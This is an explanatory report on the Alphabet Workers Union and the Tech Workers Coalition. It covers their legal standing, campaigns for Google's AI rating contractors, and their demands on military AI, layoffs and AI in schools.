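# The Alphabet Workers Union, the Tech Workers Coalition and their stances on AI

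## Who are the Alphabet Workers Union and the Tech Workers Coalition, and what power do they have?

The Alphabet Workers Union-CWA (AWU) is a trade union for people who work for Alphabet, Google's parent company, in the United States and Canada. The Tech Workers Coalition (TWC) is not a union but a volunteer network that teaches people across the technology industry how to organise at work. Both have supporters inside companies that build frontier AI (the most capable general models of the day), and both have made demands about how those companies develop and use it. Whether groups like these would help to slow frontier AI, or would resist a slowdown because it threatens their members' jobs, depends partly on what they want and partly on what they can do. American labour law mostly determines what they can do, and it gives them much less power than people might expect a union to have.

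### From protest to union

Google employees had repeatedly protested before they formed a union. In 2018 they pressured the company into letting a Pentagon AI contract lapse and limiting forced arbitration, which sends employees' legal claims to a private arbitrator instead of a court (Eidelson, *Google employees unionize, escalating tension with management*, 2021). Staff also walked out that year over large payouts to executives accused of sexual harassment. The Alphabet Workers Union says management ignored four of the walkout's five demands and retaliated against the organisers.

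The Communications Workers of America (CWA), a national union mostly of telecoms, media and airline workers, began supporting activist employees at Google in 2019. In December 2020 the general counsel of the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that runs union elections and rules on labour law complaints, accused Google of illegally firing, interrogating and surveilling some of them. Google denied wrongdoing and said the employees had seriously violated its policies.

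AWU went public a few weeks later, on 4 January 2021. WHYY's *Google workers launch union to press grievances with executives* reported 226 signed membership cards from half a dozen offices. Membership passed 900 within a month, according to *Alphabet Workers Announce Union* by CODE-CWA, the CWA's tech organising project. In its notice *CWA Local 9009*, the union called members to a May Day meeting in 2023 to mark the launch of its own branch. It had spent the previous two years in a CWA branch based in New Hampshire.

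Under the union's *CWA Local 9009 Bylaws* (2023), members elect an executive board by secret ballot, normally for three years, and can overrule it at a membership meeting or by referendum. Dues are 1% of total pay until members ratify a first contract. Membership is open to employees, managers below director level, and contractors, who work on Google's products but are paid by another firm.

AWU's members differ widely in pay. In its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the union estimates that many engineers pay about $3,000 a year in dues and many contractors $400 or less, which implies annual pay of roughly $300,000 for the engineers and $40,000 or less for the contractors. AWU passes a flat $25 per member per month, or $300 a year, to the CWA. That leaves about $2,700 from each of these engineers and at most $100 from each contractor, so the engineers fund most of AWU's own spending, including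 its campaigns for contractors.

AWU is still small. It had about 1,200 members in October 2022, and the undated *Frequently Asked Questions* gives "over a thousand". Alphabet reported a workforce of over 190,000 in a March 2026 securities filing, according to *4,500 Google Employees Demand Job Security Amid Big Tech Layoffs* (2026) by KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster. AWU's membership is equal to roughly 0.6% of that number. The 190,000 includes people in countries where AWU does not recruit and excludes contractors, who became the majority of Alphabet's global workforce in 2018, but no plausible correction would raise the share far above 1%.

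### What a minority union can and cannot do

AWU is a minority union, though it prefers the term "pre-majority". Workers join it individually, and it has neither majority support nor a legal right to bargain for the whole workforce. Under the National Labor Relations Act of 1935, an employer has to bargain only with a union chosen by a majority of workers in a defined group, called the bargaining unit. A union usually starts by petitioning the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which typically requires interest from at least 30% of the proposed unit, as Courthouse News noted when AWU launched. The NLRB then decides whether the unit is appropriate and holds a secret ballot. If most voters favor the union, the NLRB certifies it, and the employer must negotiate in good faith over everyone in the unit, though it does not have to agree to anything.

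AWU did not try this for Google as a whole. It had far too few members to succeed, and its open membership was a further obstacle. Catherine Fisk, who teaches labour law at Berkeley, said in KUNC's public radio report *After years of activism more than 200 Google employees form a union* (2021) that current law makes it almost impossible for one union to represent contractors alongside regular employees. AWU could have excluded contractors and worked towards an ordinary election, but it chose to admit them and forgo one.

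The Act still protects workers who act together over their pay and conditions, whether or not they have a recognised union. AWU can petition, protest, talk to the press, strike and file complaints. In February 2025, for example, it filed an NLRB complaint alleging that Hitachi, an Alphabet vendor, had barred Google AI contract staff from discussing pay and fired one of them for raising it (Eidelson, *Alphabet AI workers were illegally silenced about pay, complaint alleges*, 2025). Janice Fine, a labour scholar at Rutgers, told Fortune (2021) that insiders are well placed to damage a company's reputation, and that the union could also expose projects it thought unethical and help governments with antitrust investigations.

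This sort of pressure sometimes works. CODE-CWA credits AWU's early campaigns with getting a data centre worker her job back and winning extra pay for interns. More recently, AWU has credited its job security petition with the voluntary exit packages that Google has offered to over 70,000 staff. If the union is right, that is a large win for its size. The petition is better evidence of AWU's reach, since 4,500 employees had signed it by July 2026, nearly four times the union's last dated membership count.

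Workers who protest have less legal protection the further the subject is from their own jobs. A protest about wages is well protected, but an engineer's protest about what a model might do to the rest of the world has much less protection if it has no link to working conditions. Most AI safety campaigning is of this second kind.

### Joint employers and the YouTube Music case

AWU can still win recognition one small unit at a time, and so far it has done so among contractors. The first were retail staff in Kansas City for Google Fiber, Google's internet service. Fortune (2022) reported that they voted 9 to 1 for the union in March 2022 and that their petition named the staffing firm BDS Connected Solutions as the employer. Google itself had no duty to negotiate, which is a serious limitation if, as contractors often say, Google decides how they work.

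Showing that Google is a joint employer would get around this. A joint employer is a company with enough control over contractors' working conditions to share an employer's legal duties. Under the NLRB's 2020 rule, a company is a joint employer if it has substantial, direct and immediate control over essentials such as wages, hours, hiring, discipline and supervision.

AWU tested this in Austin, Texas, where the outsourcing firm Cognizant had run a content team for YouTube Music since 2019. The team went on strike in February 2023 over an order to return to the office, and on 26 April it voted 41 to 0 to join AWU. Google argued that it did not employ the workers. In July the NLRB upheld a regional director's ruling that Google and Cognizant jointly employed them, according to Fortune's *Union accuses Google of retaliating against workers for organizing* (2023).

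To challenge a ruling in an election case in court, an employer must first refuse to bargain and wait for the NLRB to find the refusal illegal. Google did this (Insurance Journal, 2024), and the NLRB ruled against it on 3 January 2024. Google's contract with Cognizant expired the following month. On 29 February, members of the team learned that they were losing their jobs while they were testifying before Austin City Council in support of a resolution calling on Google to bargain, according to the union's *Our Campaigns*. Google attributed the job losses to the end of the contract. AWU filed a charge against both companies.

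The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit (2025), held that the contract's expiry had made the dispute moot, because without a contract Google and Cognizant had no relationship that could make them joint employers. The court set aside both the order to bargain and the finding that Google had been a joint employer. Bloomberg Law's *Google Dodges Joint Employer Bargaining Order Via Court Test* (2025) pointed out that this deprived AWU of a precedent it could have used elsewhere. People overseas now do the Austin team's work under a different Cognizant contract.

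The team won its election unanimously and won at the NLRB each time, but it never got Google to bargain. Whatever Google's motive, a company that buys labour by contract can avoid obeying a bargaining order by litigating it and letting the contract end in the meantime.

A second case has gone further. On 8 April 2026 the NLRB ruled that Google had illegally refused to bargain with writers and designers who work on its products through Accenture, another outsourcing firm. Google told Smith that it did not object to their forming a union but was not their employer (*Google Will Appeal NLRB's Joint Employer Ruling*, 2026). Later that month the Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation sent the challenges to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states (*Consolidation Order*, 2026). These workers have had a contract with Accenture since December 2024, so their dispute is less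 likely to disappear as the Austin one did, although Google is not obliged to keep buying Accenture's services.

### What Google would have to bargain over

Even if AWU won a majority across Google, it would not have a legal say over which models the company trains. The National Labor Relations Act requires bargaining only over "wages, hours, and other terms and conditions of employment". In *NLRB v. Wooster Division of Borg-Warner* (1958), the Supreme Court held that either side may insist on its position on those subjects until talks deadlock. Either side may also propose terms on any other lawful subject, but the other side may decline to discuss them. A union that blocks an agreement to force such an optional subject breaks the law.

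The leading case on business decisions is *First National Maintenance Corp. v. NLRB* (1981). A cleaning and maintenance firm had dropped a nursing home as a client and dismissed the staff who worked there. The Court held that the firm had to bargain over the effects on the workers, but not over the decision to drop the client. It also sorted management decisions by how directly they affect the employment relationship. Employers can decide product design, advertising and financing alone, because these affect it only indirectly. They must bargain over layoff order, production quotas and work rules, which are almost entirely about employment. For decisions in between, such as closing part of a business, employers must bargain only if the benefit to labour relations outweighs the burden on the company.

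Employers must sometimes bargain with unions over outsourcing. In *Fibreboard Paper Products Corp. v. NLRB* (1964), the Supreme Court required bargaining where a company had replaced its own maintenance staff with a contractor's employees doing the same work in the same plant. But Justice Potter Stewart, concurring, wanted to exempt decisions that lie "at the core of entrepreneurial control" from the duty to bargain, and his phrase has shaped the law since.

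Training a more capable model looks like a decision about product design and investment, so Google could refuse to discuss a recognised union's request to postpone it. The union could, however, insist on bargaining over severance, or over work rules for staff whose jobs the model changes. The law therefore gives even a strong union more leverage over how AI affects its members than over the pace of AI development.

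### The Tech Workers Coalition

TWC has no bargaining rights and does not seek any. Matt Schaefer, an engineer, and Rachel Melendes, a former cafeteria worker turned organiser, started it in the San Francisco Bay Area in 2014. From early on it linked well-paid programmers with the cooks, cleaners and security guards on the same campuses, and it uses "tech worker" to cover all of them. Volunteers run local chapters, training sessions and online discussion channels, and they help people who want to unionise find a union. Participation is loose, so a membership count would not mean much.

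Joshua Carroll, a product manager at Google and a core organiser of TWC, is one example of how people come to the group. He told KQED in *Tech Workers Have Long Resisted Unions* (2026) that he had kept politics out of the office until 2023, when he learned how Israel was using Google's technology in Gaza. TWC's stated aims are better working conditions and "a real say" in how the technology its members build affects the world.

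*The Future of Tech Labor* (Sum, Konvicka and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 44 American tech organisers, some recruited through TWC's Slack channel. It cites earlier research that places TWC among the informal, mostly online networks that work across borders and outside union structures. This form lets TWC bring together people from rival companies, which the American system of company-by-company recognition makes awkward, but it also means that TWC cannot sign a contract or call a strike on anyone's behalf. Any influence it has on an employer comes through the people it trains.

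### Three meanings of "slowing AI"

People use "slowing AI" for at least three different things, and a group can support one while opposing another.

- **Delaying the training of more capable models.** This is a slowdown in the strict sense. An open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, asked for one in March 2023: a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Existing models would have stayed in use.
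- **Blocking data centres.** Residents and local governments can refuse permits for the buildings that house AI chips. Those buildings run existing models as well as training new ones, and a company that loses one site may build on another, so the effect on frontier training is indirect and may be close to nothing.
- **Restricting particular uses.** Staff at the London office of Google DeepMind, Alphabet's AI lab, are seeking recognition for two British unions. They want to end the use of Google's AI by Israel and the US military, according to Alliance News' *Google DeepMind UK staff move to unionise over military AI use* (2026). Google could grant that in full and still train its next model on schedule.

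Workers have more leverage over some of the three than others. The DeepMind organisers also want a right to refuse certain projects on ethical grounds, as Steinhorn reported in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026). That demand is at least partly about workers' own conditions, which union contracts usually cover. Local councils and voters decide fights over data centres, where a union is one campaigner among many. A delay to training is the hardest for a union to win, because American law leaves that decision to management.

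## What did the union do for the contractors who trained Bard and Gemini?

AWU has campaigned for AI contractors at three of Google's suppliers. Most are raters, who score, correct or write answers that Google uses to train and test search results and chatbots, including Bard and its successor, Gemini. At Appen, the union helped raters win a raise and got six of them their jobs back before Google dropped the supplier. At Accenture, it won a contract for a team that had already lost about two-thirds of its jobs. At GlobalLogic, it was still fighting for its main demands in September 2025.

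### What a rater does

In a typical task, a rater reads a prompt and two answers, picks the answer that better fits a set of guidelines, and marks any way the answers break them. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025) reprints an investigation by Varsha Bansal in which a GlobalLogic worker says she scored answers on whether they were true and cited accurate sources. Other raters then did the same task, and if the scores differed, the raters met to agree on one score. In practice, she said, the more domineering rater bullied the other into changing theirs.

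Under the guidelines for Bard, raters had to spot misleading content using their own knowledge or a "quick web search", but did not need to do "a rigorous fact check" to judge helpfulness, according to Alba (2023), in *Google’s Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors*. Deadlines could be as short as three minutes. One example in the instructions concerned evidence about the right dose of a blood pressure drug.

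Some contractors write answers instead of scoring them. Developers can train a chatbot to imitate those answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning. They usually use comparisons between two answers in a longer process called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* lists both kinds of work among data workers' jobs.

In the standard version of RLHF, developers first train a separate reward model to predict raters' choices. It gives each answer a score, r, and the predicted chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a one-point lead means about 73%. Developers then adjust the chatbot so that its answers get higher scores. A rater's choice can therefore affect answers to prompts that no rater saw.

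Google plays down the raters' influence. It told Alba that ratings "don't directly impact the output of our models", but said in the same statement that it collects them on a sliding scale to get better feedback "to improve these models". In 2025 it described ratings as one of many measures of how well its systems work. These statements could all be true. Under RLHF, a rating affects the chatbot only through the reward model, so its effect is indirect. Google may also use many contractors' ratings only for testing, though a poor test result could still change what it releases.

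### Appen

Appen, an Australian data company, paid some of its Google raters as little as $10 an hour. KQED reported that it also capped their hours at 29 a week, which left them ineligible for health insurance and sick leave. Google had said in 2019 that it would require suppliers to pay at least $15 an hour, but the raters said Appen never met that standard.

AWU had no right to bargain for these workers, so it relied on organising and publicity. In January 2023 the raters got what the union calls their first raise, to between $14 and $14.50 an hour. In February about 50 workers took a petition to Google's headquarters asking Prabhakar Raghavan, then head of search, to meet raters about pay and benefits. More than 850 raters eventually signed it. Later that month Appen told raters their pay would reach $15 by the end of the year. AWU estimated that up to 5,000 people would benefit, according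 to Alba (2023), in *Thousands of Google contractors just got a raise after union protested*. Google said its suppliers managed pay and benefits.

A rater on $10 an hour who worked the full 29 hours gained $116 a week, or about $6,000 a year, from the move to $14. Bloomberg had also reported on the raters' pay before the second raise, so AWU may not deserve all the credit. But the raters had received no raise until they organised, so the campaign probably mattered.

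The raters also complained about the pace of their work. Ed Stackhouse, who had rated for Google for about ten years, wrote on 15 May 2023 to the two senators leading a hearing on AI. His letter is in the hearing record, the U.S. Senate's *Oversight of A.I.* According to the Washington Post's *Raters helped train Google's AI. But after speaking out, they were fired*, he wrote that raters often had too little time for longer answers, and that exploiting them could produce a "faulty and ultimately more dangerous product".

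Appen dismissed Stackhouse and five other raters on 31 May, citing "business conditions". It had recently emailed them to offer bonuses for working longer hours on AI. AWU filed charges with the NLRB against both Appen and Google on 14 June, according to Alphabet Workers Union's *Workers Behind Google Search & Bard Results Illegally Fired for Speaking Out* (2023). Google said the dispute was between the workers and Appen, which did not respond to reporters. Nine days after the filing, Appen told all six that they would get their jobs back with back pay, according to Alphabet Workers Union's *Huge Win for Google Workers Union* (2023). The six won quickly and completely, but the win came from Appen, without a ruling on whether Google was also their employer.

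Stackhouse went to Washington that September for the AI Insight Forum, a meeting of senators, technology executives and labour leaders. According to CWA, Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO union federation, relayed his account in the meeting, and he joined her afterwards to answer reporters' questions. In *Statement from Ed Stackhouse, Google rater, AI worker*, Stackhouse (2023) said that raters often got two or three minutes for a task that took ten minutes to verify, and that an automated system could lock slow raters out for days or weeks without pay. Google had already disputed that AI flagged raters for exceeding time targets.

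On the same day, members of Congress sent a letter to Google and eight other AI companies demanding answers about data workers' conditions, according to *Rep. Jayapal, Sen. Markey Lead Colleagues in Demanding Answers from AI Companies* (Office of Rep. Pramila Jayapal, 2023).

In January 2024 Google told Appen that it would end all contracts between them on 19 March. The Alphabet Workers Union estimated in *Appen Contractors Speak Out Against Contract Cancellation* (2024) that this would affect at least 2,000 workers in the United States and Canada, and said they would get no severance. According to IBTimes UK's *Google Part Ways With Key Partner In Bard Development*, Google described the decision as part of a wider review of suppliers, and Appen said it had no warning.

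The cancellation affected about a third of Appen's revenue, so it seems unlikely that Google was targeting one group of organised raters. But it cut short the raters' gains. Stackhouse was still earning $14.50 an hour in mid-September 2023, so he could have earned the promised $15 on Google work for about six months at most.

### Accenture

The Accenture team wrote and designed Google's help pages. In 2023 some of them had to write answers for Bard instead, on anything from Shakespearean poems about dragons to faulty computer code. For a short period they also had to review obscene, graphic and offensive prompts. After one worker complained to human resources, Accenture abruptly ended the project for the American team, though some writers in Manila kept working on Bard, Alba reported. Accenture said it did not comment on client work.

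The team began to unionise in June. In July Accenture announced it would cut the team from roughly 120 jobs to about 40, and Tahlia Kirk, a trainer on the team, said the company had told staff to train replacements in the Philippines and India. AWU filed an NLRB charge alleging retaliation. According to Alba and Eidelson (2023), in *‘Incredibly suspicious’*, Accenture said it had made the decision before anyone notified it of union activity, and Google said the changes were meant to save money and improve efficiency. The timing gives AWU reason to suspect retaliation but does not prove it.

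The workers nevertheless voted overwhelmingly for AWU, Roth reported that November in *Google contractors objected to reading obscene Bard prompts*. Their December 2024 contract with Accenture guarantees remote work, 30 days' notice of layoffs and six weeks' severance, and bans software that monitors keystrokes and mouse movements. These terms would have helped the people who lost their jobs in 2023. AWU's summary of the main terms does not mention a right to refuse AI training work, which was the original grievance.

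Google took no part in that contract. In *Accenture d/b/a Accenture Flex and Google, LLC, as joint employers* (2026), decided in April, the NLRB ruled that Google had unlawfully refused to bargain since about 11 October 2024. The board did not reconsider whether Google was a joint employer, because Google had already lost that argument in the election case. Google said it had stopped setting pay and benefit standards for Accenture's staff in July 2024. The board answered that Google could have raised this before the election case closed in November 2024, but had not. The board also did not decide whether the 2023 layoffs were retaliation, because the complaint concerned only the refusal to bargain.

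The NLRB ordered Google to bargain on request and to post a notice to employees. It rejected the union's request for stronger remedies, including compensation for losses caused by Google's refusal to bargain. One member dissented and would have granted them. The decision is not final, and because the NLRB cannot enforce its own orders, Google risks contempt only if a court enforces this one.

Bloomberg Law's *Google’s Challenge to Joint Employer Ruling Heads to Ninth Cir* (2026) reports that AWU also challenged the decision and that the case is before the Ninth Circuit, which has largely sided with the NLRB. CWA's *Alphabet Workers Applaud NLRB's Decision to Hold Google Accountable* noted that the workers were already negotiating a second contract with Accenture at the time of the ruling.

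### GlobalLogic

GlobalLogic, a subsidiary of the Japanese conglomerate Hitachi, started rating Google's AI in 2023 with 25 "super raters" and had about 1,800 raters by January 2025. Many super raters had been teachers or held advanced degrees. Some worked for GlobalLogic directly and others through staffing agencies, and the agency workers earned about two-thirds as much, according to *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (Fraizer, 2025). WIRED reported a similar gap in September 2025, with direct employees earning $28 to $32 an hour and agency workers $18 to $22. Workers told Bansal that starting pay was lower, at $16 for generalists and $21 for super raters.

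On 21 January 2025 Ricardo Levario, one of the first 25, and other union members used the company's social channels to send colleagues a survey about pay and conditions. Two weeks later GlobalLogic banned the use of those channels during working hours. In a recording AWU gave to Eidelson, a manager encouraged staff to "share memes" but said it was not really appropriate to share talk about money and benefits with everyone. Levario complained to Hitachi. GlobalLogic's head of human resources replied at 8:59 the following Monday morning, and by 1 p.m. Levario had lost his job.

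Fraizer reported that union membership tripled after the dismissal. GlobalLogic then fired Michael Bailey, another super rater, who had shared a recording of his disciplinary meeting in a private union chat. It also fired a third worker, who had warned colleagues that taking on management duties could affect their right to join the union. Levario and Bailey filed complaints with the NLRB, but President Trump had removed a board member in January, which left it too few members to decide cases. Google said the raters were "employees of Hitachi, not Alphabet", and GlobalLogic declined to comment.

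In April the workers published a letter demanding better pay parity and job security. GlobalLogic had already laid off hundreds of people that year, and by September it had roughly 1,500 raters left. That month, AWU-CWA and TechEquity reported that the raters were still fighting for standard pay, fair raises, paid leave and job security. The campaign had recruited members and drawn press attention but had not yet changed the terms of the job.

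Some raters suspected that they were also training their replacements. One agency worker on Google projects told the union's researchers that the team had "rated AI tasks that were literally about rating AI tasks". Such work would be a natural step in building an automatic rater, but one worker's description is not enough to show what Google or GlobalLogic planned to do with the ratings.

### The survey of data workers

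In a wider study between April and July 2025, AWU and TechEquity, an advocacy group, surveyed 160 American data workers and interviewed 15 of them for about an hour each. They tested the questions on AWU members, then posted the survey on social media and shared it through worker networks. Respondents named 28 employers, so the results cover more than Google. TechEquity and AWU-CWA's *AI Raters/Data Workers Survey* told participants that one purpose was to support organisations that build "worker power".

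The median respondent earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. A quarter relied on public assistance, and 23% had health insurance through their employer. People with grievances had more reason to respond, so these percentages may not hold for American data workers in general. The survey is better evidence that certain problems occur at many vendors than of how common those problems are.

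One of the report's headline figures is that employers "regularly" assign 87% of workers tasks without adequate training. That seems to count everyone who did not answer "never", including the 37% who said it happened sometimes, meaning at least once a month. A more useful figure is the 46% who said it happened several times a week or more.

### Does rushed rating make the product less safe?

The raters argue that haste makes ratings worse and that worse ratings make the chatbot more dangerous. The evidence for the first claim is fairly good. Workers at different vendors described the same pressure over more than two years, and Bloomberg saw documents showing the three-minute deadlines. Some raters admitted guessing which answer was better because they had no time to look things up, according to Search Engine Land's *Google search quality raters shift focus to chatbot response rating*. More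 than half of the survey respondents who had target times said the targets were often too short for accurate work.

Google has also made it harder for raters to decline work they do not understand. In December 2024 it told Gemini contractors to stop skipping prompts, including those about health, for lack of expertise. Instead, they were to rate the parts they understood and add a note about the rest. Andrew Lauzon, a GlobalLogic super rater and AWU member, said managers told raters to ask Gemini when they did not know something. If so, some ratings partly measured agreement with Gemini, which is a poor way to find its mistakes. Fortune's *A.I.’s exploitation of human workers could come back to bite it* (2023) had already described a related problem on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where some contractors were using AI to label data.

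Evidence for the second step is much weaker. Random mistakes partly cancel out when Google collects many ratings, but mistakes in a consistent direction do not. If hurried raters favour fluent answers over accurate ones, RLHF will push the chatbot towards fluency. Short deadlines could plausibly do harm this way, but the workers' accounts do not measure the effect. One rater caught a model recommending ginkgo for tardive dyskinesia, a movement disorder, which shows that raters see dangerous errors but not that rushed raters let more of them through. Google also says that some raters who worried about accuracy may have been assessing tone or presentation, and that it has other ways to improve accuracy.

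Google could test the claim by giving one group of raters three minutes and another fifteen, training a model on each set of ratings and comparing the errors. Without such a test, the case for longer deadlines is reasonable but unproven. The case that low pay itself makes chatbots less safe is weaker, since a better-paid rater with three minutes would be just as rushed. The harms at issue are mostly bad medical advice, misinformation and offensive content. Better ratings might reduce those but do little about the larger dangers that lead some people to want a slowdown.

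### Did the campaigns ask Google to delay or withdraw a model?

None of the three campaigns appears to have made such a request. The Appen petition sought a meeting about pay and benefits, and Stackhouse asked regulators to talk to workers and write rules to protect them and the public. The Accenture workers wanted a say in their working conditions, and the GlobalLogic letter was about pay and job security. *AI and Labor*, the Alphabet Workers Union's own account of its early AI campaigns, describes them as a fight for worker protections.

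Longer deadlines would make each round of rating slower or more expensive, but Google could keep its release date by hiring more raters. An anonymous GlobalLogic worker came closest to calling for a delay, telling the union's researchers that companies "shouldn't be rolling these things out" because the models were not ready. AWU and TechEquity printed the remark but left it out of their recommendations, which cover areas such as wages, training, mental health care and the right to bargain.

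## What have the two groups demanded on AI, and have they called for a slowdown?

AWU and TWC have mostly demanded limits on how governments and employers use AI. AWU has also campaigned for better terms for Google staff who lose their jobs. Neither group appears to have asked Google or any other company to delay training a more capable model.

### Regulation

The Alphabet Workers Union (AWU) was weeks old when it took up its first AI dispute. Google suspended Margaret Mitchell, who co-led its Ethical AI team, in January 2021 and fired her the next month. AWU defended her publicly and says Google punished her for exposing discrimination and unethical AI practices. Google, which did not reinstate her, said she had broken its security rules by moving confidential files out of the company.

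In 2023 the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU) joined other unions and civil society groups in a letter that made eight demands of Congress on AI regulation and worker protection. AWU's account of the letter does not list the demands. The union also criticised President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. It wanted more for workers than instructions to "develop principles and best practices" and to report on AI's possible effects on the labour market. The order also required developers of the most powerful models to give the government their safety test results, but AWU's criticism was about the labour provisions. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

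AWU set up an AI committee in the summer of 2024. According to the union's *AI & Labor*, the committee looks for contract language, legislation and organising strategies that would give workers "a fair share of the value of any productivity increases" from AI. Its goal concerns who should benefit from AI, on the assumption that Alphabet will keep adopting it.

In 2025 AWU opposed a proposed ten-year federal ban on state AI regulation. The Senate rejected the ban 99 to 1, according to Public Citizen's *People's AI Action Plan Launches*. AWU was one of many opponents, so it can claim only a small part of the credit. The result matters for frontier AI because a broad ban could have blocked state safety rules for the companies that train the largest models, as well as rules about AI at work. But defending states' freedom to regulate AI is very different from asking them to slow its development.

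### Military use

Google gave up a Pentagon contract in 2018, under pressure from staff, for Project Maven, a programme to build AI into drone operations, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). Google then published AI principles that ruled out weapons work. When AWU launched, Nicki Anselmo, a Google program manager, cited Maven among the protests that showed "Alphabet responds when we act collectively", according to ITPro's *Google and Alphabet workers agree to unionize*.

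The protest changed what Google did, but Maven continued. Other contractors, most prominently the data analytics company Palantir, took over the work, and the Pentagon still got the technology.

By 2024 Google was much less tolerant of employee protest. That April, employees held sit-ins at its offices in New York and Sunnyvale over Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion deal under which Google and Amazon supply cloud computing to the Israeli government. Google fired about 50 people, by the organisers' count, and kept the contract. No Tech for Apartheid, which organised the sit-ins, later signed joint statements with AWU.

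Google dropped its pledge against weapons work in February 2025. On 9 December it announced that Gemini would power GenAI.mil, an AI service for the Defense Department's three million personnel. The Alphabet Workers Union's board responded in *AWU Statement on Google's Partnership with the U.S. Department of War* (2025) that "Google should not be in the business of war" and complained that employees could not know which military applications their work would serve. The board did not say what it wanted Google to do next.

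AWU's demands became more specific in February 2026, during a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic's contract barred the military from using Claude for mass domestic surveillance or for weapons that kill without human oversight. The Pentagon wanted both limits removed and threatened to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk if it refused. On 27 February, AWU and six other groups, including the CWA, called on Google, Microsoft and Amazon to reject the Pentagon's terms and to tell workers about contracts with the Department of Homeland Security and the immigration agencies. They also asked Congress to prohibit the use of AI for unconstitutional surveillance and violence. Amazon Employees for Climate Justice's *Major worker organizations unite against dangerous AI demands* (2026) reprints their joint statement.

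In a separate statement that day, the Alphabet Workers Union (2026) said the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to abandon "all AI safety guardrails". That overstated the dispute, which was about the two limits. The board feared that Google would give in if it faced the same pressure, and it urged staff to join the union as the only way to prevent this.

These positions are in some tension. Anthropic was defending limits inside a contract that already put Claude on classified military systems. A union that wants Google out of the business of war would presumably object to that contract even with the limits. AWU could reasonably support the limits as the best terms available, but that is a weaker demand than the one it made in December.

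TWC did not sign the February statement, but on 30 March it signed a second one with AWU, the CWA and three other groups. Congress was preparing to renew the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, and the signatories wanted it to stop federal agencies from buying Americans' data from brokers without a warrant. They also called for a ban on "AI use for mass surveillance and autonomous killing", as Amazon Employees for Climate Justice records. This is the clearest AI demand that both groups have signed.

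Google was meanwhile negotiating to put Gemini on classified systems. On 27 April more than 600 employees asked chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse. AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026) reports that the signatories included more than 20 directors, senior directors and vice presidents. "As people working on AI, we know that these systems can centralize power," they wrote, adding that the systems make mistakes, according to Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026).

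Google signed the deal at 4 p.m. the same day, according to a source cited in Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). The Pentagon soon announced classified-network agreements with Google and six other AI companies, Alliance News reported.

Staff won in 2018 and lost in 2026 because companies had learned from the earlier protests and the Pentagon had more suppliers. Companies now retaliate more often, and some sign contracts that bar them from cancelling in response to pressure from workers. The Pentagon has seven companies on its classified networks, so it could replace Google fairly easily, and Google's management knows that a rival would take the business. Staff at one company can still keep their own work out of a weapons system, which may be reason enough for them to object. To stop the military from using AI in a particular way, they would need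 either several companies to refuse together or a law, and the February and March statements asked for both.

### Jobs

AWU's largest campaign is about layoffs. Google cut 12,000 jobs in January 2023 and has made smaller cuts since. The union launched Googlers for Job Security around the end of 2024. On 16 July 2026, it delivered the campaign's petition to Pichai's office with more than 4,500 signatures, up from 2,800 in February. Roughly 100 workers attended the rally, according to The Next Web's *Google workers rally at Mountain View HQ*. Pichai did not meet them.

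The Alphabet Workers Union (2026) lists four demands:

- **Guaranteed severance.** The campaign originally asked Google to match the terms it gave staff in the 2023 layoffs, according to Alphabet Workers Union's *Statement on Google's Voluntary Exit Packages and RTO Mandates* (2025).
- **Voluntary buyouts before mandatory layoffs.** Google would have to offer people money to leave before it forced anyone out.
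- **No quotas in performance reviews.** Workers say Google's review system, known as GRAD, makes managers give a set share of staff low ratings. Google denies forcing any particular distribution, according to TechSpot's *Over 4,500 Google workers demand layoff protections* (2026).
- **Severance as leave.** Laid-off workers could stay on the payroll for longer instead of taking a lump sum. This would preserve their health insurance and give those on work visas more time to find another job in the United States.

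AWU can plausibly claim success on buyouts. Google first offered voluntary exit packages in January 2025, in its Platforms & Devices division, and has since extended the offer to over a third of its reported workforce. According to AWU's *Googlers for Job Security*, Pichai has said that the company adopted the packages after listening to employees and that the programme "gives people agency".

The campaign probably influenced the later rounds of buyouts more than the first. It was only about two months old when the first packages appeared, so Google may already have planned them. Buyouts also help management, since they cut staff with less anger and bad publicity than layoffs. They have not replaced layoffs, however. In a statement on the February expansion, the Alphabet Workers Union (2026) acknowledged that one round in Platforms & Devices still ended in mandatory cuts. The union's *Statement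 on UX Layoffs* (2025) protested further mandatory cuts among design and research staff in Google's cloud division in October 2025. The union was still making the other three demands in May 2026.

After Meta cut about 8,000 jobs in May 2026, the Alphabet Workers Union wrote that technology companies were cutting staff both because they expected AI to replace workers and to pay for their spending on AI. Google has not confirmed that AI caused its own cuts. The union's four demands, however, all concern how Google treats workers when it cuts jobs, and none would restrict which jobs it automates or how much it spends on new models.

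The petition may be only a first step. Dan Freedman, a Google engineer and AWU member, said in *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley's AI Push* (Bansal, 2026) that management was pressing staff to do more while using AI tools that did not work. He said that once the union had an understanding with Google about jobs, "we can start making more powerful demands", but he did not say what those would be.

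### AI in schools

AWU's most recent AI campaign is about a single product. On 3 November 2026 Google announced new controls for American primary and secondary schools. Gemini and Search would both be off for pupils until a school administrator turned them on. Search would include its AI features, so a school that wanted no AI would have to do without Google Search.

On 19 November, AWU published a petition, "Let Students Search", asking Google to let schools turn off the AI features in Search and keep the rest. Parul Koul, a Google engineer and the union's president, said the decision to use AI in a classroom belonged to educators (Young, 2026, *Google workers petition over AI Search rule for schools*). The union also argued that if Google loses the trust of schools, it could lose their business, and the staff who build its education products could lose their jobs.

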